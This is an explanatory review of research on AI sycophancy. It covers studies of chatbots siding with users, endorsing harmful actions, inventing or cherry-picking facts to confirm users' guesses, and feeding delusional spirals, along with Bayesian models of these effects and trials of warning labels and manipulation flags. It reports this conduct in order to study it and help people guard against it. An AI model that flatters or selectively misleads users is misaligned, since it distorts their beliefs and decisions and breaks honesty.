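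The University of Florida news item *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) slightly overstates the findings. It says that the shifting opinions became much less noticeable without the compliments. The paper reports that people found those shifts more authentic, but not how many people noticed them with each tone. The topic also has no right answer, and the chatbot that kept giving both sides was following an instruction to be balanced, so it wasn't necessarily judging the evidence.

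### Trust in agreeing and critical replies

In *Science* in March 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues began by measuring how often AI models side with people who ask for personal advice. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, between March and August 2025. The models sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They also endorsed 47% of harmful actions that users described, such as forging a supervisor's signature. On general advice questions, the models endorsed what the person had done or planned far more often than human advisers, who did so 39% of the time.

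The paper summarises this as models affirming users 49% more often than people did. That seems to be a gap in percentage points, not a ratio, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero by construction and a ratio to zero is undefined. Except for the Reddit posts, the rates leave out replies that took no clear side. The models are more than a year old, so current rates may differ.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either sided with them or criticised them. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. People who got agreement became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the replies 9–15% higher for quality, and rated their trust in the AI's competence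 6–8% higher and in its integrity 6–9% higher.

Participants often called the agreeing AI "objective", "fair" or "honest". According to Cheng and colleagues' earlier preprint, they mentioned objectivity about as often when the AI had criticised them. In the live conversations, neither version was objective. The researchers had instructed one to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, whatever had happened, so neither verdict was evidence about who was at fault.

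Some participants believed that another person had written the reply, and others believed that an AI had. Those who thought it came from an AI trusted it less, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

These experiments had no neutral version, so they can't show whether agreement raised people's trust or criticism lowered it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used GPT-5.4-mini without instructions as an ordinary assistant for comparison. They gave three other versions of the model different instructions. The "objective" version had to judge claims on their merits while remaining respectful. The mildly sycophantic one had to be supportive but could still gently point out mistakes, and the strongly sycophantic one had to put agreement ahead of accuracy.

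The table shows how the four versions behaved in automated tests. The last column gives the share of factual questions that a version still answered correctly after a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer.

| Version | Validates the user | Accepts the user's framing | Clears both sides of a quarrel | Right after repeated challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 50.1% | 20.3% | 19.4% | 81.9% |
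| Ordinary | 78.4% | 50.5% | 24.6% | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 94.3% | 58.8% | 40.7% | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 94.3% | 71.6% | 62.7% | 8.7% |

All four answered 53–54% of neutral exam questions correctly, so the instructions had changed how readily the model deferred, not its underlying knowledge.

In the first of two user studies, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of the versions. The objective version received the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction, averaging 3.66 out of 5 for respect against 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. Participants also trusted it less than the ordinary assistant (3.73 against 4.26). Their ratings of the ordinary assistant and the two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly, even though one of these three abandoned nearly every correct answer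 under pressure.

This suggests that users react more to losing the agreement they are used to than to getting more of it. It doesn't show that they knowingly prefer wrong answers, because the accuracy figures come from factual questions, whereas the participants discussed matters of opinion and so never saw the errors. The objective version may also have sounded colder, and the study can't separate the effects of tone and disagreement. As an independent opinion should, the objective version sometimes made participants less confident of their own view, in 13.9% of discussions compared with 3.6% for the ordinary assistant.

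In the second study, 198 people each used one version of the assistant to get feedback on emails they had written. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between versions. When a task is easy and the user can already do it, a deferential assistant may do little visible harm, which gives the user even less reason to notice the deference.

### A chatbot that always agrees

In an early experiment, by contrast, people relied less on a chatbot that always agreed with them. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Participants gave a first answer, consulted a chatbot and then gave a final answer. Half used the standard ChatGPT, and half used a version that Carro had built to agree with whatever they said. After the first question, using the chatbot was optional. Of the 50 people with the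 standard ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answer every time, compared with 29 of the 50 with the agreeing version.

Sixteen of those 29 had never been shown the right answers. Yet 15 of them said that the chatbot was unreliable, and 12 gave its habit of agreeing with them as the reason. They had recognised deference without being able to check any of the answers. They may have kept following the chatbot because it agreed with them, so following it only meant keeping their own answers.

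Carro concludes that people distrust the habit of agreeing itself, not just the errors it causes. The participants' ratings only partly support this, because trust in the agreeing version fell significantly among people who were shown the right answers but not among those who weren't.

The deference was also unusually easy to spot. Carro describes it as highly exaggerated, and some participants attributed this to the prompt they had been told to enter, which drew the chatbot's attention to their beliefs. Carro rejected 70 of the original 170 participants, either for not following the instructions or because the custom chatbot had malfunctioned and given accurate answers. Excluding the malfunctions left only conversations in which the chatbot agreed consistently. Real assistants defer only some of the time, which would be harder to notice. The questions were also simple, and a person who asks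 for a month and gets their own guess back can see at once that something is odd. A student who gets forty lines of working code in support of a mistaken theory has much more to think about.

### Tests that Reddit users devise

Some users do notice deference, and describe online how they detected it. *LLM Sycophancy* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analyses what users of r/ChatGPT, a large Reddit forum, said about detecting sycophancy and coping with it. It draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025.

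Many users look for flattery, such as replies that open with "Perfect" or call an ordinary question phenomenal. Others have invented tests similar to the planted error and the reversed-view test. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up proposed business ideas they knew to be weak, and it supported every one. Another sent an angry tirade, and ChatGPT said that the person behind it had "lashed out". When the user then claimed to be that person and to have been quite calm, ChatGPT praised them for being collected. The test wasn't perfectly controlled, because the second message added a few excuses, but the outburst was the same both times.

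Comparing two chatbots is a weaker test. One user gave the same proposal to ChatGPT, which approved it, and to another chatbot, which rejected it outright. This shows that the two differ, but the second might reject good proposals too.

*The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) describes a user who argued with ChatGPT over information they believed was wrong. ChatGPT backed down only after the user asked Gemini to verify the mistake and shared screenshots. The user took this as an admission of error. It may have been, but an assistant that yields to pressure would also have backed down if it had been right.

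Some users try to prevent deference by hiding what they want to hear. One user used to mention feeling unwell after eating a banana and ask whether bananas are an allergen. They now ask for the benefits and drawbacks of bananas, and have found the answer more balanced. But the new question leaves out the symptom as well as the suspicion, so someone with a real allergy could miss a warning.

Users can recognise flattery without knowing what to do about the answer. One user skips the first paragraph of every reply, which removes the compliments but leaves the verdict. Another became sure that a project would succeed because ChatGPT encouraged them, then gave up on it after realising how readily ChatGPT pleases people. This was an overreaction, because if the encouragement was worthless as evidence, the user should have returned to their earlier level of confidence, not below it.

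These accounts can't show how often users notice deference, because people who never noticed it had nothing to post. No one checked whether the users' conclusions were right, either. At least one user recognised deference from knowing the situation, not from anything in the reply. This user, in Noshin and Sultana's study, said that ChatGPT had validated all their suspicions about a colleague, and realised only later that they had been reading too much into things.

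### Which cues track deference

Praise is the cue people mention most, but it is a poor guide to deference. In the tests by Naveed and Fain, the mildly and strongly sycophantic versions validated users equally often, yet one kept the right answer under pressure about five times as often as the other. The ordinary assistant also validated users in 78.4% of its replies, and the strongly sycophantic version did so only 1.2 times as often. The ordinary assistant left out validation nearly four times as often as the strongly sycophantic version, so the absence of praise is a better clue than its presence. But this works only because the same instructions produced both the praise and the deference. A developer could train a model to stop flattering users without making it any more likely to contradict them.

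An assistant's tone can vary separately from its verdict, so tone can mislead users in both directions. An example reply from Bo and colleagues' low-sycophancy chatbot begins, "Great idea, but let's correct some misconceptions". A user who distrusts enthusiasm might dismiss that reply, even though it goes on to correct her. Conversely, the woman with the headache might read, "The reported symptoms are consistent with sinus inflammation." This sounds like a clinical finding, but an assistant could have written an equally dry sentence about migraine if she had suggested that instead.

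Some of Bo's students treated a cheerful, agreeable tone as a sign that the answer might be false, and one said they would "rather have the chatbot be rude". Others found friendliness encouraging and asked more questions because of it. Neither reaction depends on whether the assistant is deferring. Cheng and colleagues compared the same replies written in a warm, human-like style and a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to how much an agreeing reply convinced people that they were in the right.

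Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training models to sound warmer made them more deferential, so a user choosing between two models could reasonably take warmth into account. Warmth is much less useful for judging a single reply from an assistant that is always warm. A user who tells her assistant to be curt may only remove the sign that would have made her suspicious. If it still defers to her, Sun and Wang's results suggest she may find it more authentic than before.

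Long or detailed replies are no better as a sign that an AI's agreement reflects evidence. Five students noticed a difference but didn't connect it with sycophancy, and three of them had picked up on the depth of the explanations. An assistant can explain a wrong answer at length, and the readers in Kim's experiment found explanations of wrong answers just as convincing as explanations of right ones.

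Within a single reply, the most useful sign is what the assistant leaves out. Bo's students rated the low-sycophancy chatbot higher for helping them consider alternatives, and those who recognised sycophancy sometimes described it as a lack of other ideas. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the agreeing AI was significantly less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider that person's point of view. So the woman has some reason for suspicion if an assistant supports her theory about her sinuses without mentioning another possible cause. A reply that does mention other causes is less reassuring, because an assistant that defers can name migraine in passing before agreeing with her. Sun and Wang's balanced chatbot listed both sides because its instructions required it to.

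Checking whether a chatbot's answers are consistent is the most direct way to detect deference, but it requires more than one reply. When Bo and colleagues asked about real chatbots, 12 of the 24 students recalled ones that had given inconsistent answers to keep agreeing with them. Eight of those 12 had just used a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic and had not recognised its sycophancy. They knew that chatbots do this, but in the experiment they had stated each mistaken idea as their own and had no second answer to compare with the first.

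## What a perfectly rational user could detect

Most of Bo's students didn't notice that a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic was deferring to them. If they were just careless, a better reasoner would have noticed. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by simulating a user who is an ideal Bayesian. Each piece of evidence changes her confidence by exactly the amount that probability theory requires, given what she assumes about its source.

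The researchers wanted to explain why some people become certain of outlandish things after long conversations with a chatbot. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. Allan Brooks believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy, but their delusions kept getting worse.

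### The simulated conversation

The user wants to know whether vaccines are safe, and in the simulation they are. She starts out 50% sure. In each round she first states an opinion, choosing it in proportion to her beliefs, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time. The chatbot then looks up two facts, such as news headlines, and reports one. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it. The user then revises her confidence.

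In an impartial round, the chatbot reports one of the two facts at random. In a sycophantic round, it reports whatever would most increase her confidence in the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent a fact. The sycophancy rate is the probability that a round is sycophantic. The chatbot isn't set up to lead her to any particular conclusion, so any false belief she becomes certain of is a by-product of the conversation.

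A naive user assumes that every report is impartial, so each one multiplies her odds for the side it supports by 1.5 (0.6/0.4). She passes 99% confidence once the reports on one side outnumber those on the other by 12. Chandra's team ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each sycophancy rate from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, and counted those in which she ever became 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous.

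With an impartial chatbot, false certainty takes an unlucky run of facts. The chance that false reports ever get 12 ahead of true ones is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. With a chatbot that was always sycophantic, the user became falsely certain in half of the conversations, because she heard only her own opinions repeated back. Even a sycophancy rate of 0.1 made false certainty significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot.

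The researchers also simulated a chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of her opinion. It misled her less often than the sycophantic one at every rate above 0, so invention alone doesn't explain the effect. A random invention is as likely to correct her mistake as to deepen it, but a sycophantic one makes her more likely to repeat the mistake in the next round, which prompts another report supporting it.

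### Misleading with true facts

In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, preventing a chatbot from inventing facts only partly protected a naive user. The chatbot could report only true facts but still chose the one that pleased the user most. The user became falsely certain less often than when the chatbot could invent facts, but still significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot, even at a sycophancy rate of 0.1.

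The table shows why, using the probabilities in their simulation. The last two columns give the likelihood ratios.

| How the chatbot picks its report | Supports her if she is right | Supports her if she is wrong | Ratio of a supporting report | Ratio of a contrary report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from true facts | 60% | 40% | 1.5 in favour | 1.5 against |
| To please her, from true facts | 84% | 64% | 1.3 in favour | 2.25 against |
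| To please her, inventing if necessary | 100% | 100% | 1 | Never happens |

A selective chatbot can support a mistaken user 64% of the time, because only one of its two facts needs to point the wrong way. With ten facts to choose from, it could do so 99% of the time. On a subject with a large literature, an assistant can therefore nearly always find something true that supports what the user already thinks.

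The naive user gives every report a ratio of 1.5, so she overrates the supporting ones and underrates the contrary ones. If the chatbot always selects facts to please her, then once she is more than about 71% confident in the false claim, the next fact is more likely to support it than to contradict it. If it selects facts this way less than about 42% of the time, contrary facts outnumber supporting ones however confident she is, so she tends to recover. The researchers' count includes conversations in which she reached 99% confidence and later recovered.

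An assistant can defer to a user while saying only true things, by choosing facts that fit the user's view. It could tell the woman with the headache that inflamed sinuses cause pressure behind the eyes and that a blocked nose is a common symptom. If she had suggested migraine, it could have told her that migraine often causes pain around the eyes and can also block the nose. She could check every sentence in either reply and find no mistake. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) includes cherry-picking among the ways models rationalise a sycophantic answer when they reason, for example by listing only the advantages of the option they chose.

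### When the user knows about sycophancy

Chandra and colleagues then simulated an informed user. She knows how the chatbot behaves in both kinds of round, but not how often it is sycophantic. She starts by treating every rate as equally likely, then revises both her estimate of the rate and her view of vaccines as the conversation goes on.

This greatly reduced false certainty. The researchers' charts of it run up to 60% for naive users but only to 1.5% for informed ones, as PPC Land, a marketing news site, points out. On average, informed users also learned roughly how sycophantic their chatbot was. When it was highly sycophantic, they discounted its claims and stayed close to 50%, so they avoided false certainty but learned little about vaccines.

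Informed users could still become falsely certain, and they were most at risk from a chatbot that was impartial often enough to earn some trust. When the chatbot could invent facts, false certainty was significantly more common at sycophancy rates from 0.1 to 0.5 than with an impartial chatbot. It became rarer from 0.6 upwards, because a chatbot that supports nearly everything the user says is easy to recognise.

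It is unclear where real assistants fall on this scale. Chandra's team cite a 2025 benchmark by Fanous and colleagues as evidence that frontier models had a rate of 50% to 70%. But *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reports that models in that benchmark changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases. If the second figure is the better guide, those models were in the range where an informed user has difficulty detecting sycophancy.

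Restricting the chatbot to true facts had protected naive users, but informed users became falsely certain more often with the selective chatbot than with the inventing one. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selection is harder to notice. If a user states each opinion half the time, an impartial chatbot's reports will match what she has just said 50% of the time, an inventing sycophant's 100% and a selective sycophant's 74%. A single contrary report also proves that an inventing chatbot was impartial in that round, but a selective one may have had no true fact that agreed with her.

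A second reason may be that selected facts still carry some information, as the ratios in the table show, while pure inventions carry none. An informed user with a selective chatbot will therefore become certain more often, usually of the truth but occasionally of a falsehood. She might reasonably prefer that chatbot to one that invents facts and leaves her undecided.

If a rational user starts out 50% sure of a claim and understands the chatbot's methods, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the sycophancy rates she thought possible. The chance can be higher at some rates, because she doesn't know which rate applies. Occasional false certainty therefore doesn't show that she failed to pay attention, since anyone who relies on fallible evidence will sometimes be 99% sure of something false.

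### The judge who knows the prosecutor's strategy

Chandra's team compare the informed user to the judge in an example from economics. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, but the law requires him to report the result in full.

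Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict the 30 in every 100 defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor gets more convictions with one that incriminates those 30 and also 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminating result then means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough for a conviction. The judge convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 of them are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

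Her beliefs are correct throughout. She is 50% sure of guilt in 60 cases and certain of innocence in the other 40, so her beliefs average 30%, as they must. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone, but she sends 30 innocent people to prison. Because she knows the prosecutor's strategy, he can't distort her average belief, but she can respond only to the evidence he chose to produce.

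The comparison with a chatbot is loose. The prosecutor wants a particular verdict and commits to an investigation before he knows what it will find. A sycophantic chatbot sees the facts first and supports whatever the user has just said. In both cases, the person judging the evidence doesn't choose it, and knowing how it was chosen doesn't tell them what a different choice would have shown.

### Examples that fit the user's guess

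When a user is trying to discover a pattern, an assistant can also mislead her by choosing examples that fit her guess, as Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths describe in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. An impartial assistant would draw its examples from the real pattern, and enough of them would lead her to the truth.

Batista and Griffiths prove that a population of users who mistake the fitted examples for impartial ones makes no progress. Write p(h) for a user's confidence in a hypothesis h before the example. If she states each hypothesis as often as she believes it, then averaged over the guesses she might state and the examples she might get back,

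average confidence in h after the example = p(h)

If 100 users are each torn equally between two patterns, about half will name the first, see examples of it and grow sure of it, while the rest grow sure of the second. The average belief in each pattern stays at 50%, but almost everyone ends up confident. With impartial examples, all 100 would move towards the real pattern. The average stays at exactly 50% because users name each pattern in proportion to their belief in it. If they all slightly favoured the same pattern and always named it, they would all grow sure of it, whether or not it was true.

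The researchers tested the idea on people by adapting a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Their 557 participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three must be even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 gave them another set of numbers that fitted the rule.

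Suppose a participant guesses "even numbers that go up by 2", and the chatbot replies with 8-10-12. If the numbers run from 2 to 20, 8 sets fit her guess and 1,000 fit the true rule. If the chatbot picked at random from the sets that fit the rule, it would have a 1 in 8 chance of choosing 8-10-12 if her guess were right, and a 1 in 1,000 chance under the true rule. The reply would be 125 times as likely if her guess were right, which should raise her confidence from 50% to over 99%. But if the chatbot picks only sets that fit her guess, 8-10-12 has a 1 in 8 chance whether or not she is right, so her confidence should stay at 50%. Random picking could also have produced a set such as 14-4-10, which would have ruled out her guess.

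The table shows the results for four versions of the chatbot.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence, first to third round |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default behaviour, no instructions on examples | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

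The default chatbot had much the same effect as the one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. The researchers told a fifth version to be enthusiastic and validating but let it choose its own examples, and 11.8% of its users discovered the rule. Most people who saw random examples also failed to find the rule, but their confidence fell sharply, so they at least learned that their guesses were unreliable.

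Examples that contradicted a guess helped less than random ones, perhaps because they can still suggest a rule that is too narrow. The researchers' example, 2-8-14, rules out "goes up by 2" but fits "goes up by equal steps".

The gap between random examples and the default chatbot is much too large to be chance, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. The planned comparison, between the default chatbot and the contradicting one, is weaker evidence (p = .043, one-sided). More people dropped out of the random group, where about 16% gave no final confidence rating. But even if a sixth of that group had dropped out and would all have failed, about 25% would still have found the rule.

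### What the models leave out

In both papers, the user learns only from the chatbot. She can't consult a doctor or a second assistant, or start again in a new conversation. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), a later mathematical model, allows outside evidence and finds that it can reverse a false belief if it is strong and authentic enough. In Wason's original task, people also proposed their own sets of numbers. If participants could have asked about 3-5-7, they would have learned that going up by 2 wasn't enough.

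The modelled user also always reveals what she thinks, and a chatbot that selects true facts can mislead her only because her statements follow her beliefs. She could avoid this by asking a blind question, or even by tossing a coin to decide which opinion to state. If she tossed a coin, the chatbot would sometimes pick the most favourable fact for one side and sometimes for the other. Over many rounds, it would report misleading facts 40% of the time, the same rate as an impartial chatbot.

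Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal user as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot, but this limit applies only to people who depend on the chatbot as much as that user does. Someone who reasons poorly but asks her doctor may do better than a perfect reasoner who talks only to a chatbot.

In other ways the model is too optimistic. Its user knows exactly how strongly each fact bears on the question, which a novice doesn't know about sinuses. Its chatbot only reports facts without interpreting them, whereas in the real conversations examined in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), chatbots sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's belief, and 37.5% of their messages ascribed grand significance to the user. The model also keeps the sycophancy rate fixed throughout a simulated conversation. *Teacher Knows It Best*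 (2026) describes an extension by Gallacher in which the chatbot becomes more or less sycophantic depending on how satisfied the user is, which speeds up the spiral.

The percentages also aren't forecasts, because a user who starts out giving the false claim a 50% chance doesn't represent well someone who comes to believe that the universe is false. For a user who started at 1%, false reports would have to outnumber true ones by 23 instead of 12.

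### Sycophantic advice that brought people closer together

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that sycophantic advice brought people who disagreed closer together. If it mainly reinforced what people already thought, it should have pushed them further apart. In March 2026 they gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30 that included investing money, estimating a tax bill and sharing a bonus with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding.

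The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, with instructions meant to imitate ordinary consumer products. It was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's initial leaning. Yet using it narrowed the gap between the decisions of people who had leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, compared with people who hadn't used it. On the seven tasks with a correct answer, the average error fell by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the effect on the gap, 82.3% had expected it to widen.

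Extra sycophancy still did harm, cancelling nearly all of the convergence. In a third condition, the researchers told the chatbot to help participants feel confident in their leaning. The share of supporting considerations rose to 77%, and the gap was about the same as without a chatbot.

Much of the conflict with the other two papers comes from a difference in baselines, since a sycophantic chatbot can be better than no advice and still worse than an honest chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann compare it with no advice, Chandra and colleagues with an impartial chatbot, and Batista and Griffiths with random examples.

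The chatbots also differed in the information they gave. In the number game, the chatbot gave examples and left participants to work out the rule. In the decision tasks, it could state the answer directly, and 38% of the considerations it raised went against the participant. Participants converged more when it gave more facts and, on tasks with a correct answer, when it mentioned a number close to that answer.

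Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users also expect some sycophancy and correct for it. In their model, the assistant has its own estimate and shifts it towards the user's view. Suppose two people estimate a quantity at 40 and 60, and the assistant's own estimate is 50. It shifts its answer by 5 towards each person's estimate, telling them 45 and 55. If both know about the shift, they correct the answers back to 50. They then average this with their own estimates and end at 45 and 55, which halves the gap between them. If the assistant unexpectedly shifts its answer by 15, telling them 35 and 65, they correct for only 5 and end where they began, much like participants with the more sycophantic chatbot.

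Consistent with this explanation, the gap shrank by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly and by 0.10 among the rest, perhaps because regular users know what to expect. But people can converge without making any correction. In the example, two people who took 45 and 55 at face value would end at 42.5 and 57.5, still closer together than before. People can also converge without becoming more accurate, and 23 of the 30 tasks had no correct answer against which to check accuracy.

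An average also doesn't rule out rare disasters. Participants received four or five replies per conversation, too few for even a naive user in the simulation by Chandra's team to reach 99%. They were also deciding about things like coffee and lottery tickets, and Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identities are at stake.

Their participants' confidence was a poor guide to how much the advice had helped. On tasks with a correct answer, confidence rose about equally with the ordinary chatbot (0.16 standard deviations) and the more sycophantic one (0.17), although the more sycophantic one seems to have improved accuracy less. On the other tasks, confidence rose significantly more with the more sycophantic chatbot (0.20) than with the ordinary one (0.13). If the woman with the headache feels more confident in the sinus explanation after a conversation,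 she can't tell from that feeling whether the assistant gave her new information or only arguments for what she already believed.

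## Interface designs that could make deference visible

A user who suspects deference can ask a question without revealing her view, or ask again claiming the opposite view, but few people will do this for an everyday question. An interface could help by telling users that assistants sometimes defer, showing whether the assistant deferred in a particular answer, or reducing the effect of deference on what users believe.

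These aims call for different designs. Users would learn only that deference happens from a banner above the chat, but they could see it in a panel containing the answer that someone with the opposite view would have received. An assistant that asks about symptoms before giving an opinion might reduce the effect of deference without making it visible. A design can also achieve one aim and fail at another. The woman with the headache could read a banner, accept that chatbots flatter people, and still end the chat more confident that her sinuses are to blame.

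### Warning labels

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people each talk to a chatbot for eight turns about a real quarrel of their own. They instructed the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as justified. One group saw no label, and each of the others saw a different banner above the chat throughout. The plainest banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." Another warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The last repeated that warning and added that such behaviour harms people's relationships and well-being.

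The plain notice had no detectable effect on any measure. The table compares the other two groups with the unlabelled group, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Sycophancy warning | Sycophancy warning with harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
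| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

These effects are small. With a difference of 0.11, if we picked one person who saw the warning and one who didn't at random, the one who saw it would rate the chatbot as less objective about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning did nothing. People who saw the warnings also felt just as understood and cared for as those who didn't.

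The study does not rule out that labels slightly reduce a chatbot's influence on people, although the researchers conclude that labels change only how people see it. The estimated effects on people's belief that they were right are nearly as large as those on perceived objectivity, but only the effects on perceived objectivity are statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a benefit as ruled out only if the 95% confidence interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 or more. For belief in being right, the intervals for the two sycophancy warnings include improvements of up to 0.19 and 0.20.

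The experiment also had no group with an impartial chatbot, so we can't tell how much influence a label could have removed. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared sycophantic and neutral chatbots in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation, people who used the sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person in the conflict more than those who used the neutral one. If the chatbot in the label experiment barely changed people's minds, even a perfect label would have had little effect.

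Ye, Kraut and Rathje (2026) studied a written warning and a video of an AI validating both sides of the same conflict. Their paper's title gives a similar result: *Individual-level interventions against sycophantic AI reduce its appeal but not its persuasiveness*. The video is in effect a reversed-view test run by someone else. It can convince viewers that an AI will side with anyone, but it can't show them whether the AI was simply siding with them in their own conversation.

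Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons why warnings might fail. People may consider a warning when they consciously assess the chatbot, while the flattery works by making them feel understood. They may also accept that other people fall for flattery but doubt that they do. Or a warning might make people rely on the chatbot more because they feel they understand it.

A permanent banner also looks the same above a deferential answer and an independent one, so it can't help a user tell them apart. At best, it can make her discount all agreement by the right amount, but only if she knows how often the assistant defers. She can't learn that from the words "may agree", which fit both an assistant that defers constantly and one that rarely does. The informed user simulated by Chandra and colleagues had a great advantage, because she knew exactly how the chatbot chose its replies and could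 estimate its sycophancy rate over 100 rounds.

### Laws that rely on disclosure

California's Senate Bill 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must repeat the notice at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. New York's Senate Bill S9051B would prohibit AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors.

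Ibrahim and colleagues cite both bills in discussing lawmakers' interest in warning labels. They point out that recent proposals focus on disclosing that the chatbot is AI, the notice that changed nothing in their experiment. Most participants probably already knew they were talking to an AI, so the notice could still serve its main purpose of stopping people from mistaking a chatbot for a person. But someone who knows a chatbot is AI can still take its agreement as an independent opinion, so lawmakers shouldn't expect the notice to protect people from deference.

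### Why warnings work better against persuasion

Warnings seem to work much better when an AI argues against the user. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Each participant discussed a political issue with a chatbot instructed to change their view, and the chatbot opposed anyone with a clear initial position. Some participants first read a short warning that AI models can have motives beyond accuracy and may present information selectively.

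The warning cut the change in people's views by about 48% (95% confidence interval: 37% to 60%), an average reduction of about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Trust in generative AI as a whole didn't fall significantly. In one experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this protected them no better than the general warning. They could probably have worked out its side from the conversation anyway.

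The direction of the influence may explain much of the contrast with the sycophancy labels. People can keep their opinion by resisting a persuader, which is more appealing than giving up support for it by resisting a flatterer. The studies also differ in subject, since one measured political attitudes and the other people's judgements of their own behaviour.

Halving an AI's influence isn't always good, though. Every chatbot in these experiments was trying to persuade, so the results can't show whether warned users would still listen to an accurate correction. Orchinik and Rand call for research on making people more discerning rather than more sceptical. General scepticism could hurt a user worried about deference, because she might dismiss the assistant's objections along with its agreement. In the simple model, those objections remain strong evidence however often the assistant defers.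 A better label might therefore state that the assistant's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems and that its disagreement deserves attention.

### Flags on individual messages

A flag that appears only on some answers could help users distinguish them from the rest. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, a 2026 paper, argues for identifying sycophancy as it occurs, because users are unlikely to notice it at the time.

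Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface of this kind to expose manipulation. It names the tactics a chatbot uses in each message, highlights the relevant words, explains what hidden incentive the tactics might serve, and summarises the tactics used so far. In an experiment, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Those who had the interface moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those who didn't. They also thought the chatbot was less reliable and less ethical, and its advice more biased.

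Researchers interviewed 12 people who had tried a prototype. Participants paid most attention to short tags directly below the flagged messages. They rarely used a panel beside the chat that listed everything in detail, and found the amount of information overwhelming. The flags added little when the manipulation was obvious, so the researchers made the chatbot's manipulation subtler for the main experiment.

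Every participant in the main experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so a person who distrusted anything flagged would have done well. The result doesn't show how false alarms would affect trust in an honest assistant. Deference is also harder to flag than the tactics this interface names, such as flattery and appeals to authority, which leave traces in the wording. A dry sentence about inflamed sinuses may read the same whether the assistant judged the symptoms or copied the user. When Gema's team had a model judge from single replies how much the assistant had tailored them, the model did only moderately better than guessing.

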